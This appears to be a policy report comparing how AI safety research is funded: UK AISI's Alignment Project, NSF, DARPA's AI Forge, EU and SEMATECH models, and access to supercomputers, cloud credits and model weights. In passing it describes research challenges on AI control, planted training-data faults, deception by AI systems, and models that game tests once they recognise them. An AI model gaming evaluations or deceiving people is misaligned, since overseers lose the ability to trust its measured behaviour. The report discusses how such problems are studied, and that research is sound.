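| **Funders** | 16 public bodies, companies, charities and investors | NSF, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures |
| **Who selects** | A selection board, advised by a review panel | NSF, advised by outside reviewers |
| **Total** | £27 million | $10.9 million |
| **Awards** | 60 | 11 |
| **Average award** | About £450,000 | About $990,000 |
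| **Length of projects** | Usually 6–24 months | Up to three or four years |
| **Who can apply** | Universities, nonprofits and companies worldwide | US universities and nonprofits |
| **Deadline and announcement** | 10 September 2025; 20 February 2026 | 26 May 2023; 31 October 2023 |
| **Feedback after rejection** | None for individual applicants | Full text of the reviews |

The American awards are larger mainly because they last longer. The average American award, spread over three or four years, is about $250,000–330,000 a year, compared with £225,000 (about $300,000) for an average Alignment Project grant spread over two years.

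### Choosing from 800 applications

UK AISI selected the projects in two stages. Every applicant first sent a short expression of interest, which the institute assessed for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's ability to do the work. It invited 101 applicants to write a full proposal and gave each a "research sponsor", an adviser who helped improve the plan and budget over three or four weeks. A panel separate from the sponsors then assessed the full proposals, so that nobody judged a proposal they had helped write. A selection board made the final decisions.

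The institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The 60 successful projects come from eight countries, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. About one in eight applications reached the second stage and about 59% of those succeeded, so the overall success rate was at most 7.5%.

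A two-stage application process avoids a lot of wasted work when the success rate is this low. If a short application takes two days and a full one takes ten more, 800 short and 101 full applications take about 2,600 days. If all 800 applicants wrote full proposals from the start, they would spend at least 8,000 days, over 90% of it on proposals that fail. The times per application are guesses, but the saving is large under any realistic assumption.

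But the first stage may have been too quick. The UK government's *The Alignment Project* scheduled one week for it, from 10 to 17 September 2025. If UK AISI kept to that timetable, it assessed more than 110 applications a day. Hurried reviewers tend to trust familiar names and methods, which is a particular problem for a fund that wants to attract people from other fields. Some newcomers evidently got through, such as the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, whose team received a grant to apply the economics of incentives and information to the control of AI systems.

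It is also unclear why the fund supported only 60 projects after reaching £27 million. If Irving's £13–17 million was the extra cost of supporting all of the roughly 100 promising projects, the whole group would have cost £28–32 million. The full proposals may have cost more than expected, the panel may have rejected some that the fund could have paid for, or part of the £27 million may not have been for grants.

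Funding the 41 rejected finalists at £450,000 each would have cost about £18 million, less than 2% of what philanthropic funders expect to give to AI safety in 2026. Some of the 41 probably deserved to be rejected, but Coefficient Giving is short of staff, so a list of proposals that experts have already improved and assessed should be valuable to it. A pooled fund can ask applicants at the start for permission to share their proposals and reviews with other donors. It should keep the list in any case, because the rejected finalists are a good comparison group for measuring later whether the grants worked.

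UK AISI gave rejected applicants no individual feedback. Writing to more than 700 people would have taken a lot of work, but sending a score on each of the five criteria would have taken little, since an application had to pass all five. NSF sends applicants the full text of their reviews. NSF's second deadline, in January 2024, came 11 weeks after it announced the first awards, so rejected teams had time to use the comments and reapply.

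The Alignment Project's five criteria do not include effects on capabilities. One of its grants supports work at Stanford on an optimiser (the procedure that adjusts a model during training) whose results should be easier to predict. The researchers will also test whether a technical change makes training faster and improves performance. NSF's call excluded proposals that would improve safety mainly as a by-product of better general performance. The Stanford project might well pass that test because its main aim is predictability, but the rule would require reviewers to consider its effect on capabilities.

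Conflicts of interest are hard to avoid in such a small field. The Alignment Project gave a grant to LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who is also one of the project's expert advisers. The advisers' stated role is to guide the fund's direction and research focus, while the panel and board handle the applications, and UK AISI checks for conflicts from the first stage. The grant is therefore not evidence of favouritism, but such grants would be easier to defend if funds published which advisers and reviewers had stayed out of which decisions.

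### Contracts and payment

UK AISI planned to notify applicants between 5 and 19 November 2025, eight to ten weeks after the deadline. It allows about as long for its Challenge Fund, which it finances alone and which gives grants of up to £200,000, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Grants*. The plan therefore allowed almost no extra time to work with ten funders and award much larger sums. The government announced the awards on 20 February 2026, three months after the last planned date, though applicants may have heard earlier. NSF took about as long from deadline to announcement, but it had told applicants to expect a wait of up to six months.

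Delays do more harm when projects are short. UK AISI recommended 4–6 months for projects it funded directly and 6–24 months for the others, and preferred projects to start within about two weeks of signing. A university may need several months to hire a postdoctoral researcher, who will hesitate to move for a six-month post. UK AISI allowed time for recruitment if the applicant included it in the plan. But any doctoral student's work on the grant had to fit within the project, and the fund did not pay for training. Such grants mostly pay for the time of existing researchers, so they do little to reduce the shortage of skills.

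The funders offered a standard agreement and typically did not negotiate its terms. This is sensible with several funders, because each of them might have to approve a change that one university wants. A university whose rules conflict with the agreement may have to turn the money down, so a fund should publish the full text before the deadline. The agreement ends if the lead researcher moves to another university. In a field where people change jobs often, it would be better to let the grant follow the researcher, provided the new university accepts the same terms.

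The fund pays monthly in arrears, after the grantee has reported on its progress. A nonprofit that spends a £450,000 grant evenly over 18 months spends £25,000 a month. If each payment arrives two months after the end of the month it covers, the nonprofit has spent £75,000 before it receives anything. A large university can easily cover that, but a new research group may have to borrow. UK AISI said it might make one payment in advance in exceptional circumstances. A fund could do this routinely for small nonprofits and deduct the advance from the last payment.

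Companies could also apply, but they could receive venture capital in exchange for shares instead of a grant. This suits a start-up that expects to sell a safety product, but not a company whose results would mostly benefit others, because an investor has no more reason than the company to pay for those benefits.

### Funders who cooperate and grantees who work alone

The Alignment Project brought 16 funders together, but it did not require its grantees to work with anyone. It allowed joint applications and favored neither large teams nor single researchers. Grantees typically have a monthly call with their research sponsor, which connects each project to UK AISI but not to the other 59 projects. Two groups could build nearly identical tests without knowing it, or a theorist could need an experiment without knowing that another grantee is already running it.

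NSF did a little more to connect its grantees. It requires them to attend a yearly meeting, tells them to budget for it and encourages their students to come. The call did not ask for partnerships, but six of the 11 projects involve more than one university, so many academics evidently form such teams without being asked. Teams that include both a university and a company are harder to arrange, and companies could not apply to NSF's programme.

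A pooled fund can encourage cooperation fairly cheaply. A meeting for two people from each of 60 projects, at £1,500 a head, would cost £180,000, or 0.7% of £27 million. The fund could also hold back some money for joint projects that grantees propose after they have met, since few of them know when they apply who else will be selected. Requiring applicants to find partners before the deadline would be a mistake, because many would name a partner and then work alone.

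### The second round

In February 2026, UK AISI and the government both said that a second round would open that summer. In mid-March, the project's website still listed a summer opening. By mid-August, UK AISI had replaced this with a notice that a similar programme was "unlikely" in 2026, though it expected to run other academic grant programmes.

UK AISI gave no reason in the notice, and there seems to be no public explanation elsewhere. The money may have run out. If the first round used all £27 million, as now stated on the website, a second round would have needed new contributions, and the coalition would have had to ask each of its 16 members again. Another possibility is a lack of staff. According to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 461*, a newsletter by one of Anthropic's founders, researchers from UK AISI's alignment team left to form a nonprofit called Sequent with the start-up Timaeus.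 The Alignment Project relied heavily on that team to review applications, so the departures would have made a second round harder to run. No available evidence shows that either was the cause.

UK AISI has not named a successor to the Alignment Project. The Challenge Fund has a similar application process, but its maximum grant is a fifth of the Alignment Project's usual upper limit. In September 2026, ARIA still listed open funding under Safeguarded AI, which may suit researchers whose work fits that programme's mathematical approach.

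UK AISI had told rejected applicants that they could revise their proposals for future rounds. Some may have spent the spring doing so, and a university may have kept a researcher on in the hope of a grant. NSF included both deadlines in its original call, with about $10 million planned for each year if funds were available. The programme is now archived, but it had promised only two rounds. A pooled fund can also announce both deadlines at the start if it asks its members to commit money for two rounds before the first opens. If they will commit to only one, the fund should not announce a date for the second.

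## Running a joint research programme

In a joint programme, the partners first agree on a list of problems, and researchers then propose ways to solve them. DARPA, NSF and CAISI launched one, AI Forge, in June 2026. The Alignment Project's funders instead agreed on a subject and then waited for researchers to suggest projects. Drawing up a list of problems takes time, but a company that helped to choose a problem has more reason to lend its models and use the results.

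### Why AI Forge exists

*AI Forge*, the research agenda for DARPA's programme of the same name, identifies a gap between what AI companies develop and what the armed forces and intelligence agencies need. A military AI system may have to act faster than people can supervise it, work with old equipment and pass strict certification. Solving these problems brings no quick commercial return, so companies invest little in them. The programme pays universities to do the early, uncertain research, in the hope that companies will invest once the work looks less risky.

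The research is meant to be precompetitive, meaning rival companies can share it because none expects to sell the results directly. NSF bases the programme on the principle that such research can speed up AI adoption by industry and federal agencies, while DARPA more cautiously calls this a hypothesis.

Faster adoption and safer AI are different goals. Suppose one project finds a way to make a model reliable enough for military use, and another proves that no current model is reliable enough. Both are good safety research, but only the first speeds up adoption. Judging projects by how many agencies used their results would undervalue the second.

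### Setting the agenda

In January 2026, eight leading frontier companies, the chief AI officers of more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies, and other officials met at a workshop and agreed on the problems. The resulting report lists 15 research challenges, five in each of three areas:

- **Interpretability:** the causes of a model's behaviour, failures that appear only after many steps, automated explanations, systems that act on their own, and the evaluation of AI used for scientific discovery
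- **AI control:** steering models, tracking where their components come from, containing them, intervening while they run, and predicting their performance from tests
- **Adversarial robustness:** corrupted training data, attackers who adapt, groups of interacting AI systems, systems that keep learning after deployment, and credible benchmarks

The test-recognition detector from the earlier examples would fit the challenge on predicting performance, because DARPA notes there that capable systems can game a test once they learn they are being tested.

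The partners chose the challenges, but America's AI Action Plan, the Trump administration's 2025 strategy, had already called for a DARPA-led programme on all three areas.

DARPA's account of the workshop mentions no universities. DARPA asked universities about their capabilities in June, after it had published the challenges. Companies and agencies therefore set the first agenda together, and the universities that will do the research had to work within it.

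It makes sense to start with the companies because they know which problems they don't plan to work on, and a funder needs that information to avoid paying for research that would happen anyway. But companies also have a reason to suggest work they would otherwise have to pay for themselves, and to leave out problems that would embarrass them. Academics could have challenged those choices. A future programme could publish a draft agenda for comment, or invite a few researchers who agree not to apply in the first round.

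DARPA can correct the list of challenges, because it promised a review every six months in its launch announcement, *AI Forge* (2026). By late November 2026, the second version had nine challenges in four areas, according to *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* by GovSignals, the company that runs the programme's online platform. The new area, AI assurance, concerns whether people can justify their trust in a system for a particular task. It includes the evaluation of scientific results, which the first report had placed under interpretability. AI control now has a separate challenge on AI systems that carry out research and experiments on their own.

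Frequently revising the challenges suits a fast-changing field, but it is harder on universities, which may need more than six months to hire people for a new subject. A rejected team can submit a revised idea in a later cycle, but only if the idea fits that cycle's challenges.

### From abstract to contract

GovSignals' *About AI Forge* describes the procedure:

1. A university joins the AI Forge forum.
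2. Riverside Research, the nonprofit that administers the programme, publishes a call. Each university may submit one abstract of up to five pages, on one challenge.
3. A governing council selects the teams that will present their ideas at a "Pitch Day".
4. After the presentations, the council chooses the winners.
5. Riverside Research negotiates a subcontract with each winning university.
6. The team works for 12 months and then demonstrates its results to the council.

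A university does not need an existing federal contract to join, according to GovSignals' *AI Forge Research Forum*. The page already listed the first cycle as closed on 27 August 2026, less than three months after the launch.

Limiting each university to one abstract keeps the council's work manageable. By late August, 129 universities had joined the forum, so the council could receive at most 129 abstracts from them, whereas the Alignment Project received over 800 applications. But much of the selection now happens inside the universities, where a research office may favour its best-known group. These offices had already gathered information for DARPA's June request, which allowed one response per university. The University of Colorado Boulder's research office, for example, used its *NSF-DARPA Request for Information* page to ask people across the campus to send in their expertise and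 past work for a single coordinated response.

Suppose a university has four excellent teams. Only one can lead an abstract, but members of the other three can join abstracts led by other universities without counting towards their own university's limit. To involve all four teams, the university therefore needs partners elsewhere before the call opens. This may produce more cooperation between universities than a direct requirement would, since the teams have a real reason to look for partners.

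Universities also need to be careful about endorsing more than one team, because DARPA counts only the first abstract from each university that meets the rules. In June, it used the latest response it received from each. Researchers may submit directly if the university's administration has signed a letter of endorsement, so an administration that signs two letters could let a hasty team shut out a better one.

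DARPA has used pitch days before, and the format can evidently bring in newcomers. At a 2024 pitch day on AI for biotechnology, DARPA made awards to 42 of 77 presenters, and 29 of the 42 had never worked with the agency. However, those awards were worth at most $300,000 each, and DARPA could sign the agreements the same day. AI Forge offers several times as much and negotiates a subcontract after the event.

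Presentations also favour good speakers, and a council that hears many in a day may reward confidence over careful planning. Written technical reviews would help counter this. Universities pay for their own travel to Pitch Day, although teams can present online. The forum's website describes the council's role but does not name its members, so applicants cannot tell whether the council includes companies that might benefit from a project. The council should publish its membership and record who stays out of each decision.

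To speed up contracting, DARPA used its request for information, *AI Forge Program* (2026), to ask each university whether it had ever signed a subcontract with US government terms within 30 days of being selected. It asked those that had not to explain which terms usually caused delays. Other funders could copy this question. If 60 of 129 universities object to the same clause, rewriting it once would take less work than negotiating it with each of them.

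### One-year projects

The lead researcher on an AI Forge project must spend at least 20% of their time on it for the full 12 months. The budget can pay for professors, postdoctoral researchers and students, but a university that recruits a doctoral student will need another source of money after the first year.

The Multidisciplinary University Research Initiative (MURI), a long-running defence programme, funds much longer projects. According to ExecutiveGov's *DOW Picks 20 University Teams for $150M MURI Awards*, its 2026 awards average about $7.5 million over five years, or $1.5 million a year. That annual amount equals the most that an AI Forge project could receive for its single year in the first cycle. A MURI team can therefore spend at about the same rate for five years, long enough to train a student from start to finish.

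Long awards attract a lot of competition. For 2026, reviewers screened 451 short papers, asked for 74 full proposals and chose 20, a success rate of 4.4%. If all 129 universities in the AI Forge forum submitted an abstract and five won, the success rate would be a similar 3.9%, for an award one-fifth as large.

Short projects let DARPA drop an approach that fails and move its money to a better one. They also suit a field where a result about today's models may be of little use in five years. But one-year projects do little to relieve the shortage of skilled people, and the published AI Forge procedure ends with the demonstration. A sensible compromise would be to offer a second and third year to teams whose demonstrations succeed. MURI already makes continued funding depend on progress.

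### What the sums cover

Figures for AI Forge's budget differ. In June, DARPA expected projects to cost between $750,000 and $3 million or more, and planned several awards a year. The first cycle capped project budgets at $1.5 million. In October, the Department of War, as the US Defense Department now calls itself, announced a figure of $40 million.

The first two figures may be closer than they look. The $1.5 million covers salaries, student costs, travel, subcontractors and indirect costs such as buildings and administration. It excludes computing, which applicants estimate separately and which has no fixed limit. A project with the full $1.5 million and $1 million of computing would use $2.5 million, well within the range DARPA gave in June. DARPA did not say whether that range included computing.

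Under a fixed cap, indirect costs make a large difference to how much research a grant can fund. If a university charges 50% on top of the direct costs of research, a $1.5 million budget pays for $1 million of research. At 25%, it pays for $1.2 million. Universities with high rates can therefore offer the council less work for the same price.

The $40 million appears in a department announcement reprinted by The St. Kitts Nevis Observer. The department and NSF had signed a memorandum on working together, and the announcement lists "AI Forge ($40 million)" among their initial areas of joint interest. It doesn't state how many years the money covers, how much each agency pays or whether computing is included, although the same passage gives both the amount and the years for another programme. Applicants therefore can't assume that the $40 million is an annual budget.

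If the figure is the total for project budgets, it would pay for 26 projects at the first-cycle maximum. With five projects in each six-month cycle, the money would last about two years and eight months. The figure is roughly the same as the Alignment Project's £27 million (about $36 million), but it would be divided among fewer, larger projects.

No awards from this money seem to have been publicly announced by late November 2026. At the end of August, the forum's website listed no active projects or published results. In late November, it listed no winners and still gave 23 October as the date when the next schedule would appear. The council may have chosen teams without announcing them, since contract negotiations come after selection. Until the winners are known, AI Forge provides evidence about how to design a joint programme, but not about whether this design works.

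### Who does what

The government's role is the clearest. DARPA and NSF developed the programme, and defence and intelligence agencies supply the problems they want solved. In August, GovSignals listed 13 government sponsors, including the Army, the Navy, US Cyber Command and IARPA, the intelligence community's research agency. CAISI, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, advises on the agenda. NIST describes it as industry's main point of contact in government for testing and joint research on commercial systems.

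Universities do the research. In August, the forum's members included MIT, Carnegie Mellon, the University of California, Berkeley, and many smaller institutions, but not Stanford or Princeton. Joining does not commit a university to apply, so membership is better evidence of interest than of effort.

The companies' contribution is less certain. At the launch, NSF wrote that the forum would combine academic talent with computing power, models and expertise on the scale of frontier companies. In return, DARPA offers the companies more credibility in national security work, influence over how people will verify future AI systems, and help from university researchers. But the August list of participants included no companies. DARPA's request for information had referred to companies' "future participation in the forum", so companies evidently did not become members by attending the workshop.

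Companies could get many of the programme's benefits without joining. They helped choose the problems, and the results will normally be published under open licences, so a company that contributes nothing will receive the same code as one that lends its best model and two engineers. The government could ask for commitments at the start, such as a fixed number of staff days or access for a set number of teams. In the first cycle, teams were to use models and computing through the cloud, which a government can arrange as a customer even if no company acts as a partner.

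Nonprofits have the weakest position. Only US universities and military academies may lead a project. A university can include subcontractors, consultants or industry partners if Riverside Research approves them, so a research nonprofit such as FAR.AI could take part. National laboratories and other federally funded research centres cannot.

A nonprofit that joins as a subcontractor depends on the university for its contract and payments, and its money comes out of the same $1.5 million. If a nonprofit has built the best existing test for deception and needs $600,000 to improve it, it must find a university willing to use 40% of its maximum budget and its only abstract on someone else's tool. Allowing nonprofits to lead would be simpler and would probably attract some of the most experienced groups in the field.

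### What the national-security focus includes and leaves out

A defence ministry has unusually good reasons to pay for research on rare and severe failures. It expects intelligent opponents to attack its systems, and it may have no chance to correct a mistake. The report covers hidden faults planted in training data, deception by AI systems, goals that drift, and rare but catastrophic failures. These are also central subjects of civilian AI safety research, but few buyers of ordinary chatbots would pay for work on them.

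The focus on defence also brings political support. The administration removed "safety" from the names of CAISI and the NIST consortium, but it included this programme in its action plan. For a university that depends on public money, defence may be a more reliable justification for funding than safety, at least under the present government.

However, the agenda assumes that the military will use these systems. One challenge concerns AI that keeps learning in the field, where an enemy could feed it false data. The report states that "the operational benefits of continual learning outweigh the risks" and calls for research on making it secure. A proposal to test that claim would be hard to fit into the challenge.

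The report also defines AI control as building systems that reliably carry out human intent. This definition leaves out harm that the operator intends or accepts. A targeting system could follow every order and still kill civilians because the orders were bad. Research on the law of war, on civilian oversight or on how officers come to trust a machine's advice would need a different programme or a much broader reading of the challenges.

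Other omissions follow from the choice of partners. There is no challenge on the effects of chatbots on children, on discrimination or on jobs. Researchers outside the United States cannot lead projects, whereas the Alignment Project chose grantees from eight countries. NSF's earlier programme, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, did not share this focus on defence, but its two planned rounds are over. A US researcher with a safety question unrelated to defence may therefore have to look to philanthropy.

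Some of the agenda could also advance AI capabilities. The scientific discovery challenge is mainly about checking the results of AI systems, but according to the report it also "seeks to advance AI systems that can plan and carry out" complex computer-based research. NSF's earlier call excluded work that would improve safety mainly by improving general performance. AI Forge's council could easily apply the same rule.

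The research is just as useful to civilians despite these gaps. A method for detecting a planted fault in a military model should work on a bank's model too, and the bank will be free to use it. The gaps become serious if a government treats AI Forge as its whole AI safety programme.

### Other ways to divide the work

Joint programmes in measurement, European research and chip manufacturing made different choices about who pays and what partners must commit.

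| | AI Forge | NIST AI consortium | EU collaborative projects | SEMATECH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who sets the agenda** | Government and companies | NIST, with its members | The European Commission's calls; partners write the proposal | Member companies and the US government |
| **Who pays** | US government | Members cover their own costs | The EU, sometimes with a share from partners | Members and government, about half each |
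| **Who does the research** | Universities | Volunteers from members | All partners | The consortium's own staff, engineers on loan and suppliers |
| **What partners must commit** | Nothing public from companies | A signed research agreement | A role and budget in the project | A yearly fee based on sales |

NIST set up its consortium in 2024, according to Longterm Wiki's *US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI)*. Members joined by signing a cooperative research and development agreement, a standard type of US contract under which a federal laboratory can contribute staff, equipment and facilities to joint research but cannot pay its partners. The government can easily admit hundreds of organisations, including nonprofits, because it does not have to choose which of them deserve money.

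A lack of funding partly explains the NIST consortium's poor record. A company can send someone to a meeting at almost no cost, but an experiment needs a person's full attention for months, and no member receives money for that. NIST relaunched the consortium under a new name after it had gone years without a public record of results. NIST now says the consortium focuses on AI innovation and adoption, with six task groups on measurement and evaluation.

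Smaller groups with defined subjects are an improvement. But if the new consortium has as many members as the old one, about 280, and each joins one group, each group will have around 47 organisations. A group that size can review a draft standard but is far too large to run a study together. NIST could ask three or four members of each group to produce a specific result by a fixed date, and then publish what they deliver. A small grant to each team, for example through NSF, would pay for work that the research agreement cannot fund.

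### Compulsory partners in the EU

The EU makes cooperation a condition of funding for much of its research. Under Horizon Europe, its main research programme for 2021–2027, a standard collaborative project needs at least three independent organisations, each in a different country. At least one must be in an EU member state, and the others can be in member states or in countries associated with the programme. The partners apply together, with a plan that sets out each partner's tasks and budget.

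This solves a problem that AI Forge has left open, because a company cannot be a partner in such a project without a written role. It also encourages partnerships that exist only to win the grant. A team that needs one more country may give a small task to a partner with little to contribute. Three partners with 30%, 30% and 40% of the work are more likely to cooperate than three with 5%, 5% and 90%, although both groups meet the rule. Reviewers can check whether the project needs each partner by asking what would fail if that partner left.

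EU state aid rules limit how much national governments may subsidise a company, so that no country gives its own firms an unfair advantage. The General Block Exemption Regulation allows some aid without the Commission's prior approval. For industrial research, meaning work to gain new knowledge for developing products, it lets a government pay up to 50% of a large company's eligible costs. The limit rises by 15 percentage points if the company collaborates with a research organisation that bears at least 10% of the costs and may publish its own results.

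Suppose a company bears €9 million of the costs of a €10 million project and a university bears the rest. With the higher limit, the company could receive €5.85 million instead of €4.5 million. The extra €1.35 million is more than the university's share of the costs, so the company has a strong reason to find a university partner even if it could do all the work itself.

The two conditions closely match those of the French tax credit for collaborative research, and they protect the university better than a requirement to name a partner does. A university that pays part of the cost has a reason to care about the result, and its right to publish does not depend on the company's goodwill. But the regulation only permits the extra aid. A government still has to find the money, and it may pay €1.35 million more for a project that would have gone ahead with €4.5 million. The regulation was due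 to expire at the end of 2026, so anyone designing a later scheme will need to check the rates in its successor.

### SEMATECH and the members' own research

In 1987, 14 competing US chip companies and the US government founded SEMATECH, a research consortium to improve American chip manufacturing, which was losing ground to Japan. It spent roughly $200 million a year, and the government paid about half of that through DARPA until 1996. Each member company paid 1% of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million, so no company could join the discussions without sharing the costs.

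SEMATECH's members were reluctant to share their manufacturing secrets, so the consortium soon concentrated on the equipment that all of them bought from outside suppliers. A better machine would help every member without revealing how any of them used it. In AI, rivals can likewise work together to improve shared tests and tools for inspecting models without disclosing how they train their own.

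To find out whether membership led companies to do more research, Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-Tech R&D Subsidies*, compared the research spending of members and non-members before and after SEMATECH began. Members' total spending should rise if a consortium makes them commit to research that would mostly benefit others, and fall if it lets them share research that each would otherwise have done alone. Irwin and Klenow found that members spent about 9% less than they would have without SEMATECH, which supports the sharing explanation.

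A fall in spending can be a good result. Suppose four AI companies each plan to spend $10 million developing much the same safety test, but instead develop it together for $16 million, half of which comes from the government. Total spending falls from $40 million to $16 million, and all four companies still get the test. Each pays $2 million instead of $10 million.

The example also weakens the case for a subsidy, because the four companies had good reason to cooperate without one. Each would have paid $4 million and still saved $6 million, so the government's $8 million mostly raised their profits. Public money would make more difference to a test that none of them had planned to develop, as in the earlier example of a $10 million project worth only $6 million to the company.

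Irwin and Klenow's estimate has limits. The companies that joined SEMATECH were not a random sample, and their spending might have diverged from that of other companies anyway. Non-members may also have learned from SEMATECH's work and changed their own plans. The result is still a reason not to assume that a dollar spent on a joint programme adds a dollar of research.

In the example, the four companies save $32 million, which they could spend on making their models more capable rather than on safety. A government that pays half the cost of a joint programme could require each member to keep its own safety budget at the level of the previous three years. The companies would then have to spend the $32 million on other safety research, so they would get more safety research for the same money.

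## Providing computing power and access to models

Funders sometimes arrange access to models and computing power themselves, because a grant alone doesn't always secure them. Studying a closed model's internal computations requires the developer's consent, and studying how a fault arises during training requires unfinished versions of the model, which companies don't normally sell. Other studies use only models that anyone can download, but need more computing power than a grant covers.

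### What each level of access permits

The table shows five levels of access and what each would add to the study of test recognition from the earlier examples.

| Access | What the researcher can do | Use in the test-recognition study |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Send requests and read the answers | Compare behaviour on the same task, presented as a test and as ordinary work |
| Interface with safeguards off | See what the model does without filters and refusals | Check whether filters were hiding a difference in behaviour |
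| Fine-tuning | Train the model further on chosen examples | Plant the fault deliberately, then see whether the detector finds it |
| Weights | Record and change the internal computations | Look for a pattern that appears only in tests, then suppress it |
| Staff and internal records | Ask how the company built the model and see unpublished data | Find out at which stage of training the fault appeared |

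The public interface is enough for many robustness tests, but it can give a misleading picture of a model's abilities. Suppose a released model answers 10 of 1,000 requests for help with hacking. Either the model lacks the skill or its safeguards stop it from answering the other 990. If it answers 600 with the safeguards off, it has the skill, and anyone who gets around the safeguards can use it.

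A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and anyone with a copy can study the model's computations in full. Universities can develop a detector without asking for permission if they use open-weight models, which developers publish for download. But they can't tell from this alone whether the detector works on the most capable closed models. Companies have good reason not to share the weights of those models, since a rival or a thief could use them. Instead, researchers could send their code to the company, which would run it on its own machines and return the results. The researchers would have to trust that the company ran the right code on the right model, so the agreement should let an independent inspector watch some of the runs.

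In 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, interviewed Anthropic employees and analysed internal data that the company provided over about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. The data included test scores for unreleased models, according to a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

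METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A researcher with only a public account could not have checked either claim.

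METR's access did not include a right to publish everything it saw. According to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the details would help other developers go faster. Outsiders must therefore rely on METR's account of much of the evidence, which is still better than relying only on Anthropic's.

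Deeper access requires more security and staff time from the company, so a funder should ask for the lowest level that lets researchers answer their question.

### Public supercomputers

The UK's AI Research Resource (AIRR) lets researchers and smaller companies use national supercomputers for free. The larger one, Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia chips, according to the university's *Inside the UK’s most powerful AI supercomputer*. Running nonstop, they would supply about 48 million GPU hours a year. A GPU hour is one hour on one graphics processing unit, the type of chip that does most AI work.

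The simplest way to get computing time is the Gateway route, which the public funder UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) describes in *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*. A project can get up to 10,000 GPU hours to use within three months. That equals about five GPUs running continuously for the whole period, or all of Isambard-AI for less than two hours. Staff read the applications quickly and sort them into three tiers. The top tier comes first, with priority for new users and a partial lottery if there are too many good applications. A lottery makes sense for such small awards because ranking nearly equal applications would take more effort than it is worth. UKRI estimates that successful applicants wait about a month for access.

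No share of the computing power is reserved for safety researchers. Much safety work qualifies, because UKRI's example topics include AI methods that resist attack or whose decisions can be explained. But applicants must also explain how their project supports government priorities such as the industrial strategy, which is easier for cancer research than for theoretical work on deception by AI.

Larger awards are harder to find. The UK government's guidance, *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK* (2026), lists a route for 50,000 to 150,000 GPU hours, but that route closed to applications in January 2026. A call reposted by Startup Networks offered up to a million hours for priorities such as materials science and nuclear fusion. A safety team would have had to present its work as another listed priority, "AI-driven research and scientific discovery".

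The Gateway route provides computing time but no money, so a team's hours can expire before it has the staff to use them. If a university wins 10,000 hours in March and a grant for a new researcher in April, the hours will have expired by the time the researcher arrives in July, because UKRI doesn't let projects postpone their start after an award. A grant fund could avoid this by reserving a block of time on the machine and releasing it to each team when its staff are in place.

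UK subsidy rules also limit how much free computing a company can receive for industrial research, to 70% of project costs for a small company and 50% for a large one. If UKRI valued 10,000 hours of computing at £21,000, a small company would need a project costing at least £30,000 and would have to pay the other £9,000 itself.

Public supercomputers also fill up and become outdated. *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) describes a government evaluation that counted 414 projects at 43 universities. The AI Research Resource (AIRR) had enough capacity during the period studied, but new allocations, especially to start-ups, were beginning to strain it. Within a year, Isambard-AI fell from 11th to 15th in a world ranking of supercomputers. In October, UKRI replaced the older Dawn machine at Cambridge with Zenith, which uses AMD chips instead of Intel ones, so some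 teams will have to adapt their code.

A second report, also described by Salmon, forecasts that UK demand will grow from 33–40 billion GPU hours a year to 1.1 trillion by 2031. That is at least a 27-fold rise, whereas the government plans to expand AIRR 20-fold by 2030. But the starting figure looks doubtful, because it would require at least 3.8 million chips running all year. Isambard-AI could supply only about 0.1% of that, yet the same report estimates that national programmes meet about 15% of demand. The forecast that demand will rise is more believable than the totals, and is reason enough for a safety fund not to rely on spare public capacity.

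In the United States, NSF launched the National AI Research Resource as a pilot in which AI companies supply computing credits. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) described it as a way to widen researchers' access. Much larger pledges followed in October 2026, when, according to MeriTalk, 11 companies promised $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing for the Genesis Mission, a federal programme that applies AI to science. OpenAI promised $200 million, and Anthropic and Google $150 million each. The programme covers fields such as energy, health and space, so a safety researcher would have to show that a project serves one of its scientific aims.

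### What a cloud credit buys

A cloud credit lets a researcher use a commercial provider's machines up to a certain value. It is more flexible than a fixed slot on a supercomputer, but it ties the project to one provider and its prices. The Alignment Project offered its grantees credits from Amazon. AI Forge budgets for computing separately, so a team doesn't have to choose between hiring a postdoctoral researcher and paying for computing power. A separate budget also removes a reason to economise, so GovSignals tells applicants to itemise and justify their estimates.

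To judge a credit, a researcher has to convert it into hours and compare it with a real experiment. Gemma Scope, a 2024 interpretability project at Google DeepMind, is a useful benchmark. Its researchers trained hundreds of tools for reading the internal computations of Google's open-weight Gemma 2 models, and reported using over 20% of the computing that went into OpenAI's GPT-3. Training GPT-3 took about 3.14 × 10²³ calculations. The conversion is then:

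- 20% of GPT-3's training is about 6.3 × 10²² calculations.
- An Nvidia H100 chip running at 40% of its top speed does about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ calculations an hour.
- The project would therefore need about 44,000 GPU hours.

Prices vary by provider and contract, but at an illustrative $3 per GPU hour, an experiment the size of Gemma Scope would cost about $130,000. Amazon's credits for the Alignment Project were worth up to £5 million. Divided equally among 60 projects, they would come to about £83,000 ($111,000) each, enough for 37,000 GPU hours, or roughly 85% of the experiment. At $6 per hour, the same share would cover less than half. A Gateway award would cover less than a quarter of the experiment.

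A new team would need more than 44,000 hours because it would make mistakes and repeat some runs. Frontier models are also much larger than Gemma 2, so the same study on one would need many times more hours. A credit of this size is still a substantial contribution to work on small open models.

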